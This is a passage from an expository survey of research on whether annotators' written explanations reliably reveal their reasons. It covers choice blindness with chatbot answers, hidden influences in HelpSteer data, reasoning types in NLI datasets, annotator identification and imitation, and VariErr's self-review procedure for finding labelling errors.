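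Whether annotators explain before or after choosing probably matters too. HelpSteer3's annotators had to rate and explain each answer before choosing, so they did both of Wilson and Schooler's kinds of introspection first. A project could instead lock each label and then request a reason for a random sample of items. Annotators would still have to read everything, since any item might need a reason, but they would have less incentive to choose the answer that is easiest to defend. This would also cost less, and the project could measure how much the request changes the labels by comparing them with those from a group that never explains.

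### People can miss the cause of their own choice

Even if asking for a reason doesn't change the label, the reason may be wrong. The classic evidence is a 1977 article by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu (2026) summarizes in *Aligning to Illusions*. People choosing among four identical pairs of stockings picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position.

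In their review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that people fail to know themselves mainly because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, and less often because they are motivated to avoid unwelcome thoughts. On this view, careful and honest annotators would make the same mistakes as anyone else.

The 1977 article's evidence is uneven. One of its conclusions, about electric shocks and pills, rests on unpublished data that the article describes without statistics, according to a reader of *the limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The stockings result is also a special case, because the stockings were identical and people had no good reason to give for their choice. Annotators usually compare answers that differ, so a sincere guess about what mattered is much more likely to be right.

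In 2005 Johansson and colleagues tested more directly for false reasons. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People notice more when they already have stronger views. In a later study of moral attitudes, they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals of their answers.

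### Annotators who defended the answer they had rejected

Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers and justified ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

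The results for the justifications are more varied. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer their content came from, then checked the sorting by hand.

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 9% |
| Content from the answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Content from the swapped answer | 21% |
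| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only the third row contains clear cases of invented reasons. In one, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, was shown instead an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised that one as "specific and accurate". In the second row, by contrast, people wrote about the answer they had actually chosen, although a different one was on the screen. Among the justifications that were specific enough to trace and didn't object to the swap, 62% matched the real choice.

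The lack of objection to 91% of swaps therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the explanations were false. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The page also showed only one answer, while professional annotation tools often show both. Participants would probably catch more swaps if both answers were visible and the stakes were higher.

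The general praise may be a bigger practical problem than the inventions. More than a third of the justifications would have suited almost any answer. Wu found that when people didn't notice a swap, their justifications looked the same as genuine ones in length and timing, so the minimum lengths and timing checks that many projects rely on wouldn't have told the two apart.

An explanation usually contains two claims: that the answer has some feature, and that the annotator chose the answer because of it. Swaps test only the second claim. One participant praised the swapped answer for its "clear list of steps". That answer did contain a list of steps, and the chosen one did not, so the remark can't explain the participant's choice. It still describes the swapped answer correctly, and an editor could use it. The first claim matters most for training a model to improve answers, while the second,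 which the evidence gives the most reason to doubt, matters most for learning what people value.

Defending a choice may also influence later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given the face they had not chosen preferred it in later choices, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. An annotator who has just praised an answer for its list of steps might favor lists afterward, though Wu did not test this.

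### What the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators didn't mention

Researchers can also check a large collection of justifications for influences that people leave out. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify the topics covered in one justification per comparison. About 78% covered helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence, 24% length and 8% complexity.

The researchers then checked the justifications for 24 factors that Sharma and colleagues had compiled in 2023 for a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Only 5.9% mentioned a stylistic factor such as friendliness, humor or persuasiveness (formatting and good writing counted separately), and 1.4% mentioned a sycophantic factor, such as whether the answer agreed with the user's beliefs. Earlier work had found that both kinds of factors substantially influence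 human judgments.

Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidelines worked. The guidelines listed four criteria in order of priority: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators who applied this ranking would have little reason to reward flattery. The researchers also instructed them to prefer the shorter of two answers that seemed otherwise equal.

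But the same figures would appear if flattery and charm influenced the annotators as much as anyone else and they didn't report it. Some wouldn't notice the influence, and others might suspect it but give a reason from the official list rather than tell an employer they chose an answer for its charm. A guideline that names acceptable criteria makes both resistance to this influence and failure to report it more likely, because it affects how people judge and what they think a justification should look like. The justifications can't show which happened, because they would read the same either way.

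The dataset may contain a position effect like the one in the stocking study. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may favor what they read last, or that stronger models happened to write more of the second answers. Their list of factors doesn't include position, and an annotator probably wouldn't write that an answer was better because it came second.

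### Inferring the criteria from the choices

Another approach is to ignore what people write and work out their criteria from what they choose. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives a list of readable principles from preference data, which a developer can inspect for biases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a more statistical method, which works in four steps:

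1. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few features at a time, learns 32 ways in which the answers in the dataset tend to differ. On average, about four of them apply to any one pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs with a strong value on each feature and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the name on new pairs.
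4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The features predict choices fairly well, scoring 0.67 on average across seven datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model scores 0.77. The features also show that style is strongly associated with choices in other datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold type are associated with a 19-point higher win rate. LMArena visitors also favor an informal tone, while PRISM's participants penalize it more than any other feature the researchers compared across datasets.

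Movva and colleagues then checked their features against the written explanations people gave for their choices in 5,000 comparisons from the Community Alignment dataset. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features that applied to the pair. In a control, 33.3% matched at least one of four random features that didn't apply. If chance matches were equally common with the features that did apply, about 41% of the explanations matched for reasons other than chance.

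This is encouraging, but it mostly supports the first of the two claims in an explanation, that the answers differ in the way the annotator described. A feature applies to a pair whenever the answers differ on it, whether or not the difference affected the choice, so someone who invented a reason after the fact could still produce a match. A reason that doesn't match any feature may still be true, since 32 features can't cover everything people care about and many explanations are short.

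Criteria inferred from choices can be misread, and explanations can help prevent this. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability did 34 points worse. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The regression shows only that such answers tend to lose, so a developer might conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, although 75% of them described themselves as politically left or center. An annotator could have cleared this up in one sentence.

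### A test that could decide

Movva and colleagues did not analyze HelpSteer2-Preference, and running their method on it would be an easy first step. If friendliness predicted which answer won among pairs with equal ratings for helpfulness and correctness, we would have reason to suspect that tone influenced the annotators even though they didn't mention it. This wouldn't be proof, because friendlier answers may also be better in ways that the ratings miss. The researchers also warn that their features are correlated with choices and may not cause them. Correctness is one of the main things HelpSteer2-Preference annotators write about, but the researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

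An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers would take an answer, write a friendlier version with the same content, and compare each version with the same rival answer. Each annotator would see only one version, chosen at random, so any difference in how often the two versions win would come from the tone or from chance. Half of the annotators would use the HelpSteer guidelines and half would not, and all of them would explain their choice.

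If the guidelines work as Wang and colleagues believe, friendliness should earn a response extra votes only from annotators without the guidelines. If annotators merely leave friendliness out of their reasons, it should earn about as many extra votes in both groups, but annotators with the guidelines should mention it less. Detecting a five-point difference in win rate with 80% power takes about 1,600 independent judgments of each version within each group, which the larger preference datasets could easily accommodate. The lean toward the second answer would be even easier to test, since researchers would only have to reverse the order of the answers for a random half of the annotators.

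## What do explanations reveal that labels hide?

People sometimes misreport why they chose a label, but even an imperfect explanation can contain information that the label doesn't. LiveNLI is useful for studying this because at least ten people labeled and explained each of its 122 sentence pairs. Annotators labeled the second sentence of each pair (the statement) as entailment, contradiction or neutral, given the first (the context).

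### One label, two readings

In one pair, the speaker in the context is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the statement is "I'm so sick of summer." Contradiction got 65% of the vote and neutral got the rest. One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker had complained about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. Jiang and colleagues point out that these annotators read the pair differently. The first assumed that both sentences were about the same season, so naming a different season made the statement false. The second thought they were about two seasons and guessed how the speaker felt about summer.

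An annotator who chose neutral also thought about two seasons, but guessed that the speaker might complain about the summer heat as well. That reasoning is similar to the guess that the speaker loves summer, and both have little in common with the literal comparison of winter and summer. The labels don't group the three annotators by these similarities in their reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues found different reasons behind the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs, or 13%. The figure is rough because it depends on how much two reasons must differ to count as separate, and because a single researcher sorted the explanations for each pair.

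The explanations also show that some annotators who chose opposite labels were answering different questions, though a majority vote treats their labels as opposing answers to the same one. In one example, the context is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the statement is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. One annotator chose entailment because "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another chose contradiction because a single issue wouldn't win anyone a large following overnight. The second annotator accepted that he might have the following and disputed only the cause. Jiang and colleagues found 28 pairs in which annotators disagreed about the statement's main point.

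Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but 83% of responses had only one. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly definite views, which makes their reasons more interesting than if they had been guessing.

Highlights would not have shown these differences. In another pair, the context mentions a metaphor devised by a manipulator, and the statement is that the manipulator created a simile. Three annotators highlighted exactly the same words, "metaphor" and "simile", and chose three different labels:

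- **Entailment:** all metaphors are similes.
- **Neutral:** a metaphor isn't a simile, but the manipulator could have created a simile too.
- **Contradiction:** a simile is a different type of speech.

People who chose the same label often highlighted different words. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement on highlights with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.22 across all annotators and only 0.25 to 0.31 among those who chose the same label. Some of this disagreement is noise from the web form, which let people highlight whole clauses by dragging.

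### Sorting the reasons

Reading explanations one by one is slow, so researchers have tried to sort them into types. *LiTEx* (2025) sets out eight types for this task.

| Type of reason | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether both sentences are about the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Words with related or opposite meanings |
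| Pragmatic | Something the text implies without stating it |
| Absence of mention | Information that the first sentence doesn't contain |
| Logical conflict | Conditions that exclude each other |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Customs and likely causes, such as not wearing white to a funeral |

A trained annotator sorted the three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs by the type of reason they gave. This annotator and a second one agreed well on a separate set of 201 explanations (kappa = 0.862). In 613 of the 1,002 pairs (61%), the explanations included more than one type of reason. This share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral pairs, where many explanations point out that the first sentence doesn't mention something.

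The 61% is much higher than LiveNLI's 13%, but the two figures measure different things. e-SNLI's annotators were given the label and had to defend it, so their explanations show how many ways people can justify a label, not how many ways they arrive at it. The types also separate some reasons so similar that few people would call them different interpretations. For example, "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" counts as semantic.

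Hong and colleagues applied the same eight types to LiveNLI and to VariErr, a dataset designed to separate annotation errors from real disagreement. In each dataset, they measured how far the types of reason overlapped among four annotators who had explained the same pairs, where 1 means complete overlap. In VariErr, the overlap was 0.76 when all four chose the same label and 0.50 when they chose three different labels. In LiveNLI, it was 0.62 and 0.54. Agreement on the label was therefore a weak guide to agreement on the type of reason, at least in LiveNLI, although each LiveNLI figure is based on only about 25 pairs.

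### Can four explanations stand in for 100 annotators?

Explanations can be interesting to read without helping to predict anything. One useful thing to predict is the human judgment distribution, the share of a population of annotators who would choose each label. Measuring it directly takes many annotators; ChaosNLI, for example, has labels from 100 crowdworkers for each pair.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tested whether language models could estimate those shares with the help of a few explanations. They used 341 pairs from ChaosNLI for which VariErr has exactly four explanations by expert linguists. The models, Mixtral and Llama 3, had to answer A, B or C. The researchers converted the models' scores for the three letters into probabilities and averaged them over all six orders of the options, because models tend to favor certain positions.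 They then measured how far the result was from the crowd's shares with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

P is the crowd's distribution, Q is the model's, and M is their average. The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical. The researchers gave the models the explanations either all together or one at a time, and averaged the results in the second case.

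| What the model received | Mixtral, one at a time | Mixtral, all together | Llama 3, one at a time | Llama 3, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence pair only | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| The pair and four explanations | 0.258 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.259 |
| The pair, four explanations and their labels | 0.211 | 0.246 | 0.253 | 0.247 |

For comparison, the experts' labels alone are at a distance of 0.282 from the crowd, and an equal split between the three options is at 0.307. About 34% of the probability in Mixtral's original estimates would have to move to match the crowd's, compared with about 24% in its best estimates.

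Explanations without labels helped Mixtral but made almost no difference to Llama 3, whose estimates were already closer to the crowd's. More than half of Mixtral's best improvement came only when the researchers added the labels. No prompt contained labels without explanations, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement depended on the explanations. Averaging the model's estimate with the experts' labels might have worked as well, since combining two estimates with different errors often gives a more accurate one.

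A second experiment comes closer to a comparison with labels alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on different versions of the shares and tested it on new pairs. They scored its labels by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Shares used to train RoBERTa | Score on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3's estimates from the pair only | 0.528 |
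| The experts' labels | 0.589 |
| Llama 3's estimates with explanations, one at a time | 0.598 |
| Five ordinary labels per pair | 0.604 |
| Llama 3's estimates with explanations and labels, one at a time | 0.620 |
| Labels from 100 crowdworkers | 0.650 |

Here the explanations clearly helped Llama 3 even without their labels, although they had hardly changed its average distance from the crowd. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that this distance doesn't capture how a model's estimates vary across the whole dataset, which matters for training. But five ordinary labels did about as well as four expert explanations and are much cheaper to collect.

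### More explanations or more labels?

Jiang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar prediction task with LiveNLI and text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the Morsi answer. They gave the model example pairs with the share of annotators who chose each label, then asked it to predict the shares for a new pair. Some prompts also included an explanation for each label in the examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Jensen-Shannon distance |
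|---|---|
| 16 pairs without explanations | 0.284 |
| 16 pairs with explanations after the shares | 0.278 |
| 16 pairs with explanations before the shares | 0.272 |
| 32 pairs without explanations | 0.268 |

Doubling the number of examples did as well as adding explanations. The result is weak evidence either way, because none of the prompts did much better than an equal split between the labels, which scores 0.285. The results also varied by 0.015 to 0.034 between random divisions of the data, more than most of the differences in the table.

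The small gain from explanations may partly reflect more cautious estimates. Without explanations, the model wrongly gave at least one label a probability of zero on 40% of the pairs. When the prompt put explanations first, the model also wrote explanations before its estimate and then spread its probabilities more evenly. More even probabilities reduce the distance on pairs that people label differently, whatever the explanations contain.

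The comparison is fairer to explanations than it may look, because explaining the labels for the 16 pairs would cost roughly as much as labeling 16 more pairs if an explained label costs five times as much as a plain one. The prompt used only the longest explanation for each label, so at most 48 in total. Writing those would add about as much cost as collecting 192 plain labels, and 16 extra pairs need at least 160. However, Jiang and colleagues had to collect many more explanations before they could pick the longest.

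This experiment and the one with Mixtral and Llama 3 used explanations differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave the models explanations of the pair they had to judge. Jiang and colleagues gave explanations of other pairs, which could help only by teaching the model something general about how people disagree. Knowing that someone thinks museums draw crowds helps predict the vote on a statement about museum visitors, but it's much less helpful for a pair about winter and summer.

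### When the explanation gives the label away

Many explanations make the label obvious even when it is removed from the prompt, which researchers call label leakage. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) measured it by training models to predict the correct answer from different parts of the data in e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a collection of explanations for commonsense questions. The figures for the input alone are derived from the improvements the paper reports.

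| What the model received | e-SNLI (3 options) | CoS-E 1.0 (3 options) | CoS-E 1.11 (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input only | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| The human explanation only | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Both | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |

On e-SNLI, a model that gets only the explanation predicts the label better than one that gets only the two sentences. The annotators were told to write explanations that make sense on their own, and they used stock phrases for each label that are easy for a model to learn. Some of this leakage is harmless, since a good argument usually makes its conclusion clear, but an explanation like "the second sentence conflicts with the first" reveals the label without giving an argument.

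Mixtral and Llama 3 may have worked out the experts' labels from the explanations, in which case some of the benefit of "explanations without labels" may have come from the labels. But in early tests, the models sometimes took phrases such as "do not mention", which support neutral, as support for contradiction. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore added the prompts that stated the labels.

A common way to score explanations is simulatability, which is how much better an observer predicts the answer with the explanation than without it. The human explanations in the table score 7.8 points on e-SNLI, 21.3 on CoS-E 1.0 and 19.1 on CoS-E 1.11, but an explanation that only stated the answer would score even higher.

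Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure that corrects for explanations that give away the answer. It is meant for explanations a model gives of its own output, but it could also score human explanations. It separates explanations that let an observer guess the answer without the input from those that don't, calculates how much each group improves the observer's accuracy, and averages the two results with equal weight. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations give the answer away and raise the observer's accuracy by 9 points, while the other 100 lower it by 5. The ordinary average is a gain of 7.6 points, but the adjusted score is only 2.

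*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues) accounts for leakage by comparing each explanation with a vacuous restatement that leaks the label just as much. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) instead uses two scores, one for the information an explanation shares with the input and one for the information it shares with the label. Its baseline is random noise, so an explanation that merely restated the label would still get a high score for label information. Zhu and Rudzicz also tested free-text explanations from ChatGPT, which may leak more or less than human ones.

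These measures all assess how well an explanation supports a particular answer. To find out what information an explanation adds about the crowd's judgment, researchers could make a simpler correction by giving the model the experts' labels in both conditions and the explanations in only one.

### Recognizing who wrote an explanation

Explanations also contain information about the people who write them. Among the LiveNLI annotators that Hong and colleagues compared, one relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16% for the same pairs. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such habits are consistent enough to identify the writer.

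They used VariErr and a second dataset, R2, in which four annotators rated how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5, and explained each rating. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns the two sentences or questions into a list of numbers, *x*, and the annotator's label and explanation into another list, *z*. Both have length 1.
2. The researchers calculate *z* − (*z·x*)*x*, which removes the part of the annotation that points in the same direction as the input. This makes the result depend less on the topic.
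3. They average the results for several annotations by the same person. Differences in topic tend to cancel, while habits remain.
4. A classifier learns to recognize the four annotators on half of the items, and the researchers test it on the other half.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Annotations averaged | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100% |
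| 20 | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100% |

The increase from 57.3% to 96.4% shows that the habits are consistent, but they are mostly small. Averaging can bring out even a faint habit if it recurs often enough. Across 20 features of writing, such as length and the use of "because", the annotator's identity explained on average only about 4% of the variation in VariErr and 13% in R2. Those figures are still above what chance would produce, since identity explained less than 1% when the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item.

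The test is also easier than it sounds, because the classifier had to choose among only four people, each of whom had written hundreds of explanations. The groups of 50 come from about 230 test annotations per person in VariErr, so they overlap heavily and are not independent tests. Nobody knows how accurate the method would be with the thousands of annotators who worked on HelpSteer3.

### Style or reasons?

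Much of what identifies an annotator seems to be writing style. On single VariErr annotations, a classifier that used only the 20 writing features was right 50.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the best embedding-based classifier. The writing features alone therefore gave about four fifths of the best classifier's improvement over chance. The proportion is similar in R2, where the figures are 76.7% and 87.5%.

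Some of the habits are matters of wording. One VariErr annotator writes the longest explanations and often uses words such as "context" and "statement", while another uses clipped phrases such as "no info about". A model that learned these quirks would tell the annotators apart without learning anything about how they judge.

However, style and reasons overlap. The 20 features include negation, expressions of certainty and words copied from the input. Someone who often writes that the context "does not mention" something has a favorite phrase, but also tends to look for missing information, which affects the label they choose.

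Chen, Hong and colleagues tested whether style alone explained how the classifier recognized annotators by removing from the embeddings whatever a linear model could predict from the 20 features. With groups of 20 annotations, the classifier still identified VariErr's annotators 98% of the time, the same as before, and R2's 100% of the time. It can therefore recognize annotators without the style that these features measure. But the test removes only linear effects of the listed features, so the embeddings could still reflect, for example, an annotator's favorite word that isn't on the list. Chen, Hong and colleagues describe the classifier as measuring a mixture of reasoning and writing habits.

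The labels could also help identify the annotator, because the embeddings include them. Hong and colleagues report that one VariErr annotator chose neutral nearly 60% of the time and another 44%. In a sample of 50 labels, chance shifts such a share by about 7 points, so the labels alone would usually distinguish these two people. They would be much less useful for identifying the two annotators whose shares fall in between. In R2 the labels may matter more, since one annotator gave low scores 59% of the time and another gave high scores 79%. A classifier trained only on labels would be the right baseline for judging how much the explanations add.

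The distinction between style and reasons doesn't matter for some purposes, such as identifying annotators. Even if a project publishes explanations under random ID numbers, anyone with other writing by the same annotators might be able to match it to the explanations. Chen, Hong and colleagues also warn that a person's habits across many explanations may reveal sensitive traits, and say that models of individual annotators need appropriate consent.

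### Imitating an annotator

If annotators have stable habits, a model might learn to predict how a particular person would label and explain a new item. Chen, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each annotator's labels and explanations. They then added a stage called cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), which trains on disagreements between annotators.

For each item, CAPO treats the target annotator's response as preferred and another annotator's response as rejected. The rejected response isn't wrong, only less typical of the target. In VariErr, both responses must have the same label, so the model has to learn from the difference between the explanations. Training minimizes

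−log σ(β[r(target) − r(other)])

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant set to 0.1, and r is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the stage began. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but a higher score here means "more like this person" and not "better".

The table shows results for Qwen3, a 4-billion-parameter model, on VariErr. For the third column, another language model chose which of the four annotators' real responses each output most resembled. The last column gives the probability a classifier assigned to the right annotator, based on groups of 20 outputs.

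| Method | Correct label | Judge chose the right annotator | Classifier's probability for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples and a written profile in the prompt | 54.5% | 28.2% | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning and CAPO | 62.7% | 32.8% | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over prompting. CAPO made the outputs slightly easier to recognize but didn't improve the labels. Single outputs were hard to attribute with any method (the judge would be right 25% of the time by guessing). The model had learned an annotator's general manner much better than what that person would write about a particular pair.

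Two people also checked the outputs for 50 items and judged whether each explanation was plausible for the annotator it imitated. One approved 45.5% of CAPO's outputs, 43.5% of those from fine-tuning and 27% of those from prompting. The other approved 46%, 45.5% and 45%. Chen, Hong and colleagues note that both people ranked the methods in the same order, but for the second person CAPO and prompting differed by only two decisions out of 200.

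Training can also exaggerate a person's habits. When the researchers let CAPO compare responses with different labels, groups of outputs from a small Llama model became slightly easier to recognize than the annotators' real work. Chen, Hong and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't make the imitation more authentic. Using such a model to fill in missing annotations could produce exaggerated versions of the original annotators' work.

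Predicting a person's labels and imitating their explanations also turned out to be different skills. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, prompted with 50 examples and a profile, chose the correct label 65.5% of the time, more often than any of the fine-tuned small models. But the classifier gave the right annotator a probability of only 54% for the Qwen3 model's outputs. All of these methods learned from labels and explanations together, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person's past explanations help to predict their future labels.

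### Forecasters' reasons

Forecasts eventually turn out to be right or wrong, so people's written reasons for them can be compared with events instead of with other people's opinions. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) made this comparison for geopolitical predictions on the website Good Judgment Open and for financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings. They found that a model could identify skilled forecasters and accurate predictions from the text alone. They also suggest estimating a forecaster's confidence from the text when the forecaster doesn't state it.

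Whether the model picks up style or reasons doesn't matter much for choosing which forecasters to trust. If careful wording goes with accurate forecasts, it is useful evidence even if it doesn't cause the accuracy. But forecasters who knew this could learn to write more carefully without forecasting any better, which would weaken the evidence. A detailed argument with relevant facts is harder to fake.

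How much an explanation adds also depends on what other evidence is available. A forecaster with hundreds of resolved predictions already has a track record, which is direct evidence of skill. Explanations are likely to be most valuable for newcomers and for questions that will take years to resolve.

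## Can explanations separate mistakes from real disagreement?

When four annotators split three to one, the labels can't show whether the odd one out made a mistake or saw something the others missed. In *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and copy a passage to support each rating. One search was for how to identify a Norway spruce. Three workers rated a page relevant, and a fourth rated it "probably not relevant". All four had copied from the same description of the tree, so the fourth worker had found the evidence but apparently needed more of it than the others did to call a page relevant.

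In another search, for quotations from Sun Tzu, one worker copied a sentence that began "sun tzu said" but rated the page "definitely not relevant", probably by clicking too quickly or misreading the scale. Without the excerpts, a developer would see only two votes against pages. With them, the developer would want to correct the Sun Tzu vote and might want to keep the one about the spruce.

### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

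Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned this idea into a procedure for written explanations. It produced the VariErr dataset, and it has three steps:

1. Four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, label 500 sentence pairs. They can give a pair more than one label, and they write a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 explained labels.
2. At least a month later, the same four people see all the explained labels for each pair, including their own, without names. They say whether each explanation makes sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.
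3. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it approves their own explanation for it. If even one of them does, the label stays.

In one pair, the first sentence says a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Its author's later verdict | The other three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
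| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Approved | All approved |
| Neutral | The text doesn't give the maximum cost | Approved | All approved |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | Two approved, one rejected |
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | Rejected | All rejected |

The neutral label is kept, and entailment and contradiction count as errors. Entailment is easy to judge because its explanation gives no reason. Contradiction is harder because two colleagues found its explanation sensible, and the label counts as an error only because the person who wrote the explanation rejected it.

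If each label is counted once per pair, the annotators gave 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. There were too few erroneous labels to cover 188 pairs, so this figure probably counts pairs in which someone rejected at least one of their own explanations.

Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. The second round took 60 hours in total, or about 28 minutes per error found.

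### What a withdrawn label means

Some withdrawn labels are clearly mistakes. One annotator labeled a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia as entailment, explaining that both suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has such a speaker, so the explanation was probably meant for another pair, and all four annotators rejected it.

The procedure is less reliable when a mistake is sincere. The LiveNLI annotator who thought that all metaphors are similes would probably still approve that explanation a month later. The procedure can also discard real disagreement. Annotators see their colleagues' reasons while they review their own, so someone with a defensible minority reading might give it up after reading three explanations of another label. Hiding the names reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

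The number of errors the procedure finds also depends on how self-critical the annotators are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyzes VariErr with a model that separates the effects of annotators from those of sentence pairs. By its estimates, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explained labels. An annotator one standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21%, and one standard deviation less self-critical about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Differences between sentence pairs had almost no effect on the rejection rate.

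The same analysis gives some evidence that much of the disagreement is real. On ambiguous pairs, annotators departed from the consensus far more often, but their odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower. If the departures were mostly slips, the authors should have withdrawn more of them. (The measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations themselves, so it isn't an independent test.)

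Deleting the errors might be expected to make better training data, but in one test it did the reverse. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on VariErr's labels with and without the errors. They then compared the models' predictions for other sentence pairs with the labels of 100 crowdworkers. Removing the errors increased the mismatch by nearly half for both models, from 0.170 to 0.251 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.247 for RoBERTa. (The measure is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.)

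This doesn't show that the withdrawn labels were right. The 100 crowdworkers also make mistakes, so a model that has learned from mistakes may predict their labels better. The result may also depend on how Zuo and colleagues built their training data. They describe weighting every label on a pair equally, so deleting one of two conflicting labels changes the training target from an even split to certainty, and Kullback-Leibler divergence heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Keeping the errors may therefore help a developer predict how a crowd will vote, but a developer who wants to know which readings are defensible should remove them.

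### Can a program find the errors?

A second round of annotation is expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether cheaper methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The rankings were scored by average precision, which is higher when the errors are closer to the top.

| Method | Uses explanations? | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
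|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 21 | 17.6 |
| Datamaps | No | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 46 | 31.3 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | No | 35 | 32.5 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | No | 42 | 40.8 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | Yes | 47 | 46.5 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators, with ties broken by Datamaps | No | – | 50.4 |

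Datamaps trains a small model on the labels and flags those to which the model consistently assigns low probability. It did poorly alone, and GPT-4's top 100 contained almost twice as many errors. GPT-4 also read the explanations, but nobody tested it without them, so it may have done better just because it is a better model. GPT-3.5 read the same explanations and did worse than Datamaps. Both GPT models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

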